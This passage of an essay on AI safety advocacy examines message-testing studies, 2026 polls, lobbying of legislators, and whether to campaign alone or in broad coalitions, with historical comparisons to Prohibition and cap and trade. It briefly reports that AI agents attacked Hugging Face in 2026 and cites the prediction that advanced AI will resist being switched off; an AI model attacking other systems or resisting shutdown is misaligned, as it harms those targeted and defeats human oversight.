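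They also tested messages about AI directly, on 1,063 American adults in October 2025. They wrote 18 messages, three on each of six themes, and showed each person 15 random sets of four. From each set, the person picked the most and least compelling message. Messages about jobs did best, followed by those about children. Existential risk came last overall and last or second to last in most demographic groups, although people aged 18 to 24 ranked it fourth.

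This method only ranks messages, so one that comes last can still persuade someone who would otherwise have heard nothing. Three messages are also a small sample of the ways to talk about extinction, and a single unpopular sentence about an AI therapist lowered the average for mental health. Two of the researchers work for the Seismic Foundation, a nonprofit that had been promoting a similar conclusion since July.

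Social Change Lab came closer to measuring action in a randomised trial of 3,467 British adults in March 2026, described in *Extinction risk is not the right first sentence*. Participants read about different harms from AI and reported how willing they were to act. On an index where environmental harm scored 100, job loss scored 58, damage to relationships 38 and human extinction 14, the lowest score. By the end, more than a quarter of participants had signed a real petition for AI regulation. Anger was the only emotion that predicted action. People were also more willing to act on harms that were happening now, or that threatened others they felt responsible for.

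Two groups of researchers, using different methods in different countries, found that extinction moved the public least. Their results differed on what works instead. Jobs came first in America but did only moderately well in Britain. Trippenbach and colleagues' focus groups suggest one reason. People cared deeply about their jobs but seldom connected them with politics, because they thought retraining was their own responsibility.

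The result may also be out of date. Both tests came before the summer of 2026, when OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face. Trippenbach and colleagues argue that people judge how likely a danger is by how easily an example comes to mind. They also think *The Day After*, a 1983 film about nuclear war, could mobilise people because viewers could relate the danger to their own experience. They had seen pictures of Hiroshima, and millions remembered the bombing of other cities. The attack on Hugging Face is a much milder example, but it is real, so by the same reasoning warnings about losing control of AI should work better now than they did in 2025.

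Advocates should be wary of using their own reactions as a guide. Many of them joined the cause because a warning of extinction alarmed them, which makes them unusual.

### A reported fall in concern

*Extinction risk is not the right first sentence* reports that the Seismic Foundation surveyed more than 10,000 people in five countries and found that concern about losing control of AI had fallen from 67 to 36 per cent in two years, while campaigners were talking about extinction more than ever. The reported fall is probably a mistake, though it would be strong evidence against plain talk of extinction if it were true.

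Seismic surveyed about 2,000 people in each of the United States, Britain, France, Germany and Poland in June 2025. One survey cannot measure a change over two years, so at least one of the figures would have to come from elsewhere. Futurion's *Under ytan* (2026), a Swedish follow-up produced with Seismic, also treats the survey as a single study from the year before. Seismic's press release, *On the Razor's Edge* (2025), lists no such fall among its findings. Its only 67 per cent figure is the share of parents who would worry if their child developed a romantic relationship with an AI. Trippenbach and colleagues, who drew on the same survey, wrote in November 2025 that concern about loss of control was "holding steady" at around 60 per cent in various polls.

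The two figures are therefore not reliable evidence of a trend. Even if both are accurate, they may measure different things. More people will agree that AI could escape human control than will say that this worries them, so a pollster who asked about both on the same day could get very different numbers.

The Pew Research Center has asked the same question over several years, which allows a fairer comparison. TechSpot reports that 52 per cent of American adults in 2026 were more concerned than excited about the growing use of AI in daily life, up from 37 per cent in 2021. Pew's question does not mention extinction, but the answers give no sign that the public has stopped worrying about AI.

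### Polls after September 2026

Pollsters returned to the subject soon after Jacob Coxon's resignation. On 18 September, CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* (2026) reported that Americans wanted to slow AI development but not to stop it. Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) followed on 30 September. On 8 October, *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast* (Ortutay and Sanders, 2026) reported a poll by the Associated Press and the research centre NORC.

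| Poll | Subject of the question | Answers |
|---|---|---|
| Quinnipiac University Poll | Whether future AI could threaten human survival | 38% very concerned, 35% somewhat concerned |
| Quinnipiac University Poll | Requiring companies to meet independent safety standards, even if this slows AI down | 86% support, 9% oppose |
| Quinnipiac University Poll | What American AI companies should do about pace (four options) | 30% stop until safety can be evaluated, 47% slow down |
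| AP-NORC, from Ortutay and Sanders | Speed of AI development | 64% too fast, 27% about right, 8% too slow |
| AP-NORC, from Ortutay and Sanders | Government ensuring that AI stays under human control | About 80% call it extremely or very important |

Quinnipiac's questions about standards and pace show how much wording can matter. Of the same respondents, 86 per cent supported compulsory safety standards and 30 per cent supported a stop. Yet the two policies could have the same effect, because a company whose system failed the standards might have to stop. The question about standards asked only for support or opposition, and described the downside mildly as slower development. The question about pace used the word "stop" and offered a gentler alternative. Some of the 47 per cent who chose to slow down might have accepted a stop if the only alternative had been to carry on as before. A campaigner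 could truthfully report the answers on pace as 30 per cent for a stop, or as 77 per cent for stopping or slowing down. The policies differ as well as the wording, so comparing the two questions does not isolate the effect of wording, but it does give good reason to distrust any single figure for the popularity of a pause.

"Human control" is ambiguous too. To a safety researcher it means that an AI system cannot escape the people running it, but someone who distrusts technology companies may want control over those people. In the Quinnipiac poll, 52 per cent worried more about humans using AI to harm humanity, and 33 per cent more about AI agents acting on their own.

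Campaigners for modest rules, such as audits, can apparently avoid the subject of extinction and lose little public support. Engagious' *AI message testing August 2026* (2026) reports that people backed six policies, including government testing, incident reports and a "kill switch" for use in a crisis, whether or not they worried about future catastrophes. Campaigners for a halt have a harder choice, because the harm chatbots do to children is a good reason to regulate chatbots but not to ban superintelligence everywhere.

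### Agreement and priority

It is easy to agree with a pollster, but a vote has to cover every issue at once, so people can sincerely call something a global priority and still vote on the price of food. Rethink Priorities' *Why some people disagree with the CAIS statement on AI* cites an earlier survey in which 59 per cent of Americans agreed with the 2023 statement that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority. Many of those who disagreed thought other threats were more urgent. When Seismic asked people in 2025 to compare problems, they ranked AI below war, climate change, mental health and unemployment.

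An example with invented numbers shows why a politician might ignore a large majority. Suppose 80,000 voters in a district want stricter AI rules and 10,000 oppose them. If one in 50 supporters would switch candidates over the issue, it moves 1,600 of their votes. If one in four opponents would switch, perhaps because they work in the industry, it moves 2,500. The politician would therefore gain votes overall by siding with the opponents, even though supporters outnumber them eight to one.

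A campaign can change this result by making existing supporters care more, without converting anyone. Some signs suggest that people do care more. Zhang and Johnson's *AI becomes a top global concern* describes a poll of more than 18,000 people in 15 countries by the research firm Public First. Just over a third ranked AI development among their top concerns for the next five years, ahead of immigration and energy security. *UK Compass* reports that people in Britain who favour regulating AI are more likely to vote than people who do not.

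American voters also need a candidate to reward. Ortutay and Sanders report that few Americans think either party is better at handling AI. Until that changes, a voter who cares most about AI has no obvious way to vote on it.

### Legislators

Legislators can act on a warning before their voters make it a priority. The best evidence about them comes from ControlAI, which spoke openly about extinction when it briefed British parliamentarians. With three full-time staff, it persuaded more than a hundred parliamentarians from several parties to back AI safety measures publicly. Transformer calls their signatures on ControlAI's statement about extinction risk the group's most notable achievement.

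Members who signed took a public position that journalists and voters could hold them to, but they did not commit to vote for any bill. The great majority of the more than 1,300 members of Parliament's two houses had not signed, and the government's AI bill was still stalled in the summer of 2026.

The campaign is good evidence against the fear that politicians will stop listening to anyone who mentions extinction. It does not show that extinction was the best subject to raise, because nobody briefed a similar group of members about jobs and compared the results. Members who accept a meeting about AI may also be more sympathetic than those who decline. Signing also carried little electoral risk, since *Brits Want to Ban ‘Smarter Than Human’ AI* (Perrigo, 2025) had already reported a poll in which the public wanted far stricter rules than the government did.

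A briefing also lets a member who finds the idea absurd say so and get an answer, which a placard usually does not. ControlAI's success is therefore stronger evidence for explaining the danger plainly in person than for putting it on a billboard.

### Technical experts

Job losses were the subject that did best with the American public, but AI experts worry about them less. In survey results that Wiblin discussed with a Pew researcher, 56 per cent of the public were highly concerned about AI causing job losses, compared with 25 per cent of experts. About half of the experts would trust AI with important decisions, but only 13 per cent of the public would.

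The idea that AI could cause human extinction is less strange to experts than a campaigner might expect. Hoes and Gilardi cite a survey of machine learning researchers in which the median respondent gave a 5 per cent chance that human-level AI would lead to an outcome such as human extinction. But many experts do not know the arguments. In a survey from early 2025, only 21 per cent had heard of instrumental convergence, the prediction that advanced AI systems with very different goals will tend to pursue some of the same means, such as avoiding being switched off. The least worried experts were also the least familiar with such arguments. Explaining the arguments might worry more of them, although experts who were already worried may have sought the arguments out. Either way, experts who have never heard the arguments will probably want to hear them before accepting the conclusion.

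### The price of candour

A message experiment can help a campaigner choose her opening subject, but it cannot settle whether she may hide what she believes. If she owes people the truth about a danger to their lives, as Leahy and Gabe argue, she owes it even when it loses her signatures. The experiments then estimate how much support she would lose by being honest, and she can try to reduce that loss. She might begin with a harm her listeners already recognise, and then say that she also fears extinction and wants a halt.

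Someone who cares only about results has a reason for candour too. People who join a campaign over jobs may feel cheated when they learn that its leaders were mainly worried about something else, and opponents will want to tell them. This loss of trust might take months or years to appear, and an experiment that ends with the survey cannot measure it.

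## Single-issue campaigns and broad coalitions

Safety advocates who open with jobs or children will find other people already campaigning on those issues. Unions bargain over AI in their contracts, parents lobby against harmful chatbots, and residents go to planning meetings to stop data centres. Advocates could join these people in a broad coalition, united mostly by distrust of the companies. Or they could run a single-issue campaign on catastrophic risk alone and accept help from anyone who agrees about that, whatever else they believe.

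### The case for a single cause

The 2026 essay *AI Safety Can’t Afford a Second Cause* imagines an astronomer who finds an asteroid with a 50 per cent chance of hitting Earth in 2035. She testifies to Congress and raises money to deflect it, but between appearances she constantly posts about zoning reform. She may be right about zoning, but people will wonder how worried she can be about the asteroid. The essay compares her to many people in AI safety, who believe AI could kill everyone but still argue in public about housing, immigration and campus culture.

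The author accepts that asking governments for licences or treaties means entering politics, but calls anything beyond that "hobby politics" and argues that it makes the whole movement less credible to people who disagree. The author therefore recommends that safety organisations take positions only on AI and recruit champions in both parties, and that their public figures keep other opinions to themselves.

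The essay cites climate change as a warning. Saving the planet for our children should have appealed to everyone, but companies that stood to lose money spent decades presenting it as a left-wing cause. According to the author, activists helped those companies by speaking up on every other left-wing cause, which convinced wary Republicans that climate policy was part of a package they disliked.

A reader replied that the left was the movement's natural ally because it already distrusted the companies, and that people concerned about safety would not have gone to work for them if they had shared more of that distrust. The author answered that much of the left thinks AI is a scam, which is a poor basis for an alliance against AI powerful enough to kill everyone. Republicans such as Josh Hawley and Ron DeSantis were also worried about AI, and their party held power.

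The rule against taking up second causes is easy to apply to zoning, but harder to apply to jobs and data centres because they are AI issues. If a nurse fears that her hospital will replace her with software, whether safety advocates should join her depends on whether her demands would also reduce the risk of catastrophe, and on who else the alliance would put off.

### The case for allies

Transformer's *The AI safety movement needs normies*, from spring 2026, argues that safety advocates are too few and too alike to win without "normies", meaning ordinary people outside the AI world. A protest in San Francisco that March drew at most a couple of hundred people, mostly men and nearly all white. Alex McCoy of the advocacy group Humans First told Transformer that AI safety would never match the industry's money and influence by persuasion and had to ally with groups that had power of their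 own. He sees lost jobs, surveillance and data centres as results of the same problem, that a few billionaires answer to nobody. The essay *AI safety needs a different kind of movement* also proposes the concentration of power and wealth as common ground.

John Sherman, who runs the AI Risk Network, cares mainly about extinction but thinks campaigners have to take "side roads" to get to the subject. He wants them to approach people who are worried about their children or about the data centre behind the school, and to train local people to talk to their neighbours. Anton Leicht feared that a broad movement would neglect extinction, but Transformer answered that an issue that ranks so low among the public's concerns might not get into any law without a coalition.

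Opponents of data centres have the mass support that safety advocates lack. In September 2025 hundreds of people came to a planning meeting in Howell Township, Michigan, that normally drew about three people. According to Understanding AI's *Bernie Sanders has a plan to stop the AI industry*, more than a hundred of them spoke, the meeting ran past two in the morning, and the developer later withdrew. Spotlight PA (2026) reports that at least 75 projects worth about $130 billion stalled or failed in the first three months of 2026. Opposition also crosses party lines. Anthony Leiserowitz, director of Yale's climate communication programme, told Spotlight PA that conservative Republicans were closer to liberal Democrats on this subject than moderate Republicans were.

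But these victories may do little to slow AI. Schneier on Security's *The Fight Against AI Data Centers Is Important* (2026) finds that campaigners mostly succeed against early, speculative projects. In Saline Township, also in Michigan, local officials rejected a data centre backed by OpenAI and Oracle. The developers sued the town of 3,000 people and forced a settlement that let them build it. Companies can also try elsewhere, as one developer did when it withdrew from Matthews, North Carolina, and then proposed a similar project a hundred miles away.

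Andy Masley is a blogger who worries about advanced AI but has spent much of his time correcting claims about data centres. He cites an estimate by the computer scientist Arvind Narayanan that a one-year ban on data centres in one state would slow AI progress by about five to ten hours, even if nobody built the blocked centres elsewhere. Masley adds that companies train their most advanced models at perhaps a dozen sites, and that local opponents had not stopped any of them. Most bans would therefore make AI more expensive to use without doing much to stop companies from developing more dangerous systems.

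Job losses may eventually bring in more people than data centres do. *Think people hate AI now?* (Jackson, Ford and Irwin, 2026) points out that data centres have little material effect on most of the people who hate them, whereas AI could directly affect their work. But the labour movement has no agreed demand for safety advocates to support. Labour and technology journalist Brian Merchant told Understanding AI that the head of America's largest union federation would probably have no clear answer if asked what AI policy he wanted.

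### What allies cost

A coalition needs demands that all its members can accept, which can leave safety advocates with very little of what they wanted. Anthony Aguirre of the Future of Life Institute co-founded the Pro-Human AI Coalition, which brings together more than 50 organisations on four continents. It wants AI to be "safe, democratized, and fair", and plans to help design AI systems that are both open and safe. Someone could support all of this and still oppose the prohibition on superintelligence that Aguirre's institute called for in 2025.

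People with different motives can unite behind a precise demand if it is simple enough. Leicht's example is the campaign to take Britain out of the European Union, which drew people with many different grievances. But he doubts that they would have followed the campaign to another issue, which is a problem for a movement whose demands have to keep changing.

Allies also bring their own commitments. In *The Flood*, Leicht blames such commitments for the hostile response to the bipartisan draft of June 2026, which offered federal safety rules in return for overriding state laws. The alliance against the draft had formed a year earlier to stop Congress from suspending those laws. It ranged from Democratic insiders to right-wing populists, and Leicht thought most of its members, such as unions and child safety groups, would never give up state laws for narrow gains on frontier safety. Americans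 for Responsible Innovation ran advertisements against Lori Trahan, one of the draft's sponsors. By Leicht's account, the advertisements left out the draft's safety provisions and linked overriding state laws to murders and school shootings, and one ended with a vigil for dead children.

Leicht admitted that the draft would probably have failed anyway. He was more worried that politicians would stop proposing difficult bargains on AI safety if they expected safety groups to attack them. Trahan, at least, did not stop, as her revised FRONTIER Act showed. The alliance's firmness could still hinder safety legislation if Republicans refuse to pass any without preemption, because many of the allies would oppose that deal.

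Coalition partners may dislike each other's politics. In a North Carolina primary in March 2026, Senator Sanders endorsed Nida Allam, while a political fund led by Brad Carson of Americans for Responsible Innovation supported her opponent, who narrowly won. Phil Hazelden, a programmer who fears extinction, went to PauseAI's joint protest in London with Pull the Plug, a left-leaning group. He found most of the speeches "frankly dumb" and felt he was lending support to a general campaign against technology companies. Merchant, meanwhile, said Sanders's talk of extinction was alienating some people on the labour left.

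### The argument about water

A coalition also pressures its members to repeat one another's arguments, including weak ones. Nearly two-thirds of the speakers in Howell Township mentioned water. E&E News' *AI’s no-win choice* cites a Gallup poll in which seven in ten Americans opposed data centres, with water among their main concerns. But Understanding AI calls the water problem greatly exaggerated, and Axios' *Water joins energy as top AI flashpoint* (2026) reports that data centres use far less water than other major industries.

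Some towns nevertheless have a real grievance. In The Dalles, a small city in a dry part of Oregon, Google's data centres used about 550 million gallons of water in 2025, nearly 40 per cent of the city's annual consumption, according to *Thirst for Data* (2026). Gioino (2026), in *America's data centers are thirsty. Rural towns are paying the price*, describes developments in Arizona and Georgia that took public water without permission. An advocate can truthfully tell people in The Dalles that a data centre is straining their supply, but she would mislead them if she said that AI was draining the country's water.

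Masley thinks that repeating such claims would damage safety advocates' reputation for accuracy and also hurt their cause in other ways. He often meets people who have never tried a chatbot because they think it is terrible for the environment, so they do not see how quickly the models are improving. He considers that improvement the easiest argument for taking the danger seriously. He also fears that voters will regard a ban on data centres as the toughest policy available. A politician who supports one could then take credit for acting on AI while leaving the models themselves unregulated. He is unsure about all this, but on balance he considers the backlash neutral or somewhat harmful for AI safety.

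### The Anti-Saloon League

American campaigners against alcohol tried both a political party and a single-issue pressure group. The Prohibition Party, founded in 1869, ran its own candidates and for much of its early history also supported votes for women and other reforms. It never won much more than 2 per cent of the presidential vote. In 1896 the party split over whether its platform should cover anything besides alcohol. The "narrow-gaugers", who wanted it to cover alcohol alone, won, and the "broad-gaugers" left to form another party.

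The Anti-Saloon League, which began in Ohio in 1893, ran no candidates. It organised through Protestant churches and asked their members to support whichever candidate would vote "dry", or against alcohol, regardless of his party, other opinions or private drinking. In 1905 it campaigned against Ohio's Republican governor, Myron Herrick, who had weakened a bill that let neighbourhoods close saloons. Herrick lost to a dry Democrat, while most of the other Republicans on the state ballot won.

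The League frightened politicians more than the Prohibition Party did because a voter who switches between the major parties changes the margin twice as much as one who leaves for a third party. Suppose that 5 per cent of voters care most about alcohol and would normally vote Republican. If they vote for the Prohibition Party instead, the Republican's lead over the Democrat shrinks by 5 points. If they vote for the Democrat, it shrinks by 10. Members of a coalition that is firmly attached to one party cannot convincingly threaten to switch.

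The Anti-Saloon League accepted partial measures, first local bans and then statewide ones. In 1913 Congress stopped companies from shipping alcohol into states that prohibited it. A new federal income tax then made the government less dependent on taxing drink, and the First World War turned people against the brewers, many of whom were German Americans. In December 1917 the House of Representatives approved a constitutional amendment for national prohibition by 282 votes to 128, and the ban began in January 1920.

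In February 1933, fifteen years after the first vote, the House voted 289 to 121 to repeal Prohibition, and the states completed the repeal that December. The League had won the votes of many politicians who did not share its beliefs, and they had little reason to keep supporting Prohibition when the public changed its mind. The Depression made the jobs and tax revenue that legal alcohol would bring attractive. The League had also refused to accept even legal beer and light wine, a concession that might have kept some moderate support. Its opponents had organised single-issue groups of their own, including a large women's organisation led by Pauline Sabin, a prominent Republican.

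A movement can win a drastic law without persuading most people of its reasons, but it may not be able to keep it. Prohibition lasted almost fourteen years. That would be long enough for many versions of a pause on AI, but a permanent ban on superintelligence would need support that survived a depression or a war. AI safety advocates would also find it harder to copy the Anti-Saloon League's method of rewarding politicians who voted dry. Everyone knew what a dry vote was, whereas advocates of a halt and advocates of audits do not agree on which votes to reward.

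### The Climate Action Partnership

The United States Climate Action Partnership, founded in 2007, brought together environmental groups such as the Environmental Defense Fund and large companies such as General Electric and Duke Energy. They agreed on a single policy, cap and trade, in which the government limits total emissions and companies trade permits to emit. Even this narrow agreement required concessions, and the National Wildlife Federation left in 2009 because it considered the partnership's detailed plan too weak. The House passed a bill based largely on that plan in June 2009, by 219 votes to 212. The bill initially gave away most of the permits to win over industry. Senate leaders abandoned the effort in July 2010 without a vote.

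In *Naming the Problem* (2013), the Harvard political scientist Theda Skocpol blamed bargaining among insiders. The partnership's leaders had expected business support to bring Republican votes, but Republican politicians feared their own party's activists and voters, who had been turning against climate policy since about 2007. Unlike the campaign for President Obama's health reform, the partnership had no broad network of supporters to press senators in their home states. Skocpol recommended that a future law return the money from permits to citizens as a dividend, to give them a reason to defend the law.

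The climate writer Joe Romm replied that Skocpol had put too little blame on Obama, who he said had never pushed hard for the bill. Her comparison with health reform also calls for caution. Democrats and their allies had the 60 votes needed to overcome a filibuster when the Senate passed its health bill in December 2009, and they lost the sixtieth in January. Several Democrats from coal and manufacturing states opposed cap and trade, so the climate bill would have needed Republican votes even before January. A larger grassroots network might have helped, but it would have had to persuade voters in the states where the policy was least popular.

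This history complicates the argument of *AI Safety Can't Afford a Second Cause*, because the partnership kept to one policy and courted both parties, yet most Republicans still turned against the policy. Such discipline may keep advocates from making polarisation worse, but opponents can still create it. The partnership's failure is not good evidence against broad popular coalitions either, because its members were organisations with offices in Washington. The partnership more closely resembles an alliance between safety groups and AI companies.

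### The walkout of 20 October

A new American group called Irreplaceable is trying to build the kind of base that Skocpol thought the climate campaign lacked. According to KQED, climate activists and leaders of civil rights organisations and unions founded the group, which launched in August 2026. It has three aims: "a say" for ordinary Americans in how companies use AI, "a stake" for them in the economy AI creates, and "a slowdown" that would prevent systems posing an existential risk.

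In *Our Plan*, Irreplaceable intends to recruit people angry about electricity bills, layoffs and their children's safety, and then assemble a coalition in 2027. It would press every candidate in the 2028 elections for a commitment, and aim to have binding rules in force by 1 January 2030. This schedule is quick for a national movement, but too slow for someone who expects superintelligence in 2028. It also seems inconsistent with the slogan of the group's first national protest, "Freeze AI Now".

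The protest was a walkout on Tuesday 20 October. Four days earlier, Irreplaceable listed 22 partner organisations, including National Nurses United, the Women's March, the climate group Sunrise Movement and Stop the AI Race. On its page, Irreplaceable accused AI companies of stealing people's work, destroying jobs, wrecking the climate and spying on communities. It also cited warnings from AI researchers and executives that the companies might kill everyone. One sign at the San Francisco rally read "Water For People, Not Data Centers".

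Republicans would not have felt especially welcome. The only politicians quoted on the walkout page were Sanders and Chris Murphy, a Democratic senator, and Irreplaceable collects donations through ActBlue, a platform for Democrats and progressive causes. Even with Democrats about to control Congress, a bill will probably still need some Republican votes to reach 60 in the Senate. Leicht proposes having many separate safety organisations, so that a conservative senator can hear the case from people she trusts. Irreplaceable could be one of them, as long as the public does not come to see it as representing them all.

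KQED reported protests across 50 cities and college campuses, but only about two dozen people came to the one outside OpenAI's office in San Francisco. Four days earlier, the group's list had named 22 sites, all with details still to come. Turnout at one site is weak evidence of turnout at the others, and many people cannot leave work on a Tuesday. Still, Stop the AI Race had drawn about 200 people in the same city on a Saturday in March, with a much narrower demand. Its organiser, Michaël Trazzi, told Understanding AI that he had not tried to hold the largest possible protest. He had chosen a demand that AI companies' employees might support, that their employers pause if every other company did. A long list of partners evidently does not guarantee a crowd, because an organisation can endorse a protest without bringing its members.

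Two of the partners, Public Citizen and Humans in Control, had also signed the September letter to the Senate, which did not mention a freeze. They could do both without contradiction, just as Malo Bourgon could sign the letter while wanting a halt. The signers formed a single-issue alliance of groups with many causes. Because the letter kept to frontier AI, the conservative-leaning Institute for Family Studies could sign it beside Public Citizen without endorsing anything Public Citizen said at a walkout. PauseAI had kept some of the same separation at the London protest by having its own demands and sign-up page, but Hazelden still felt that he had lent his support to the other group's speeches.
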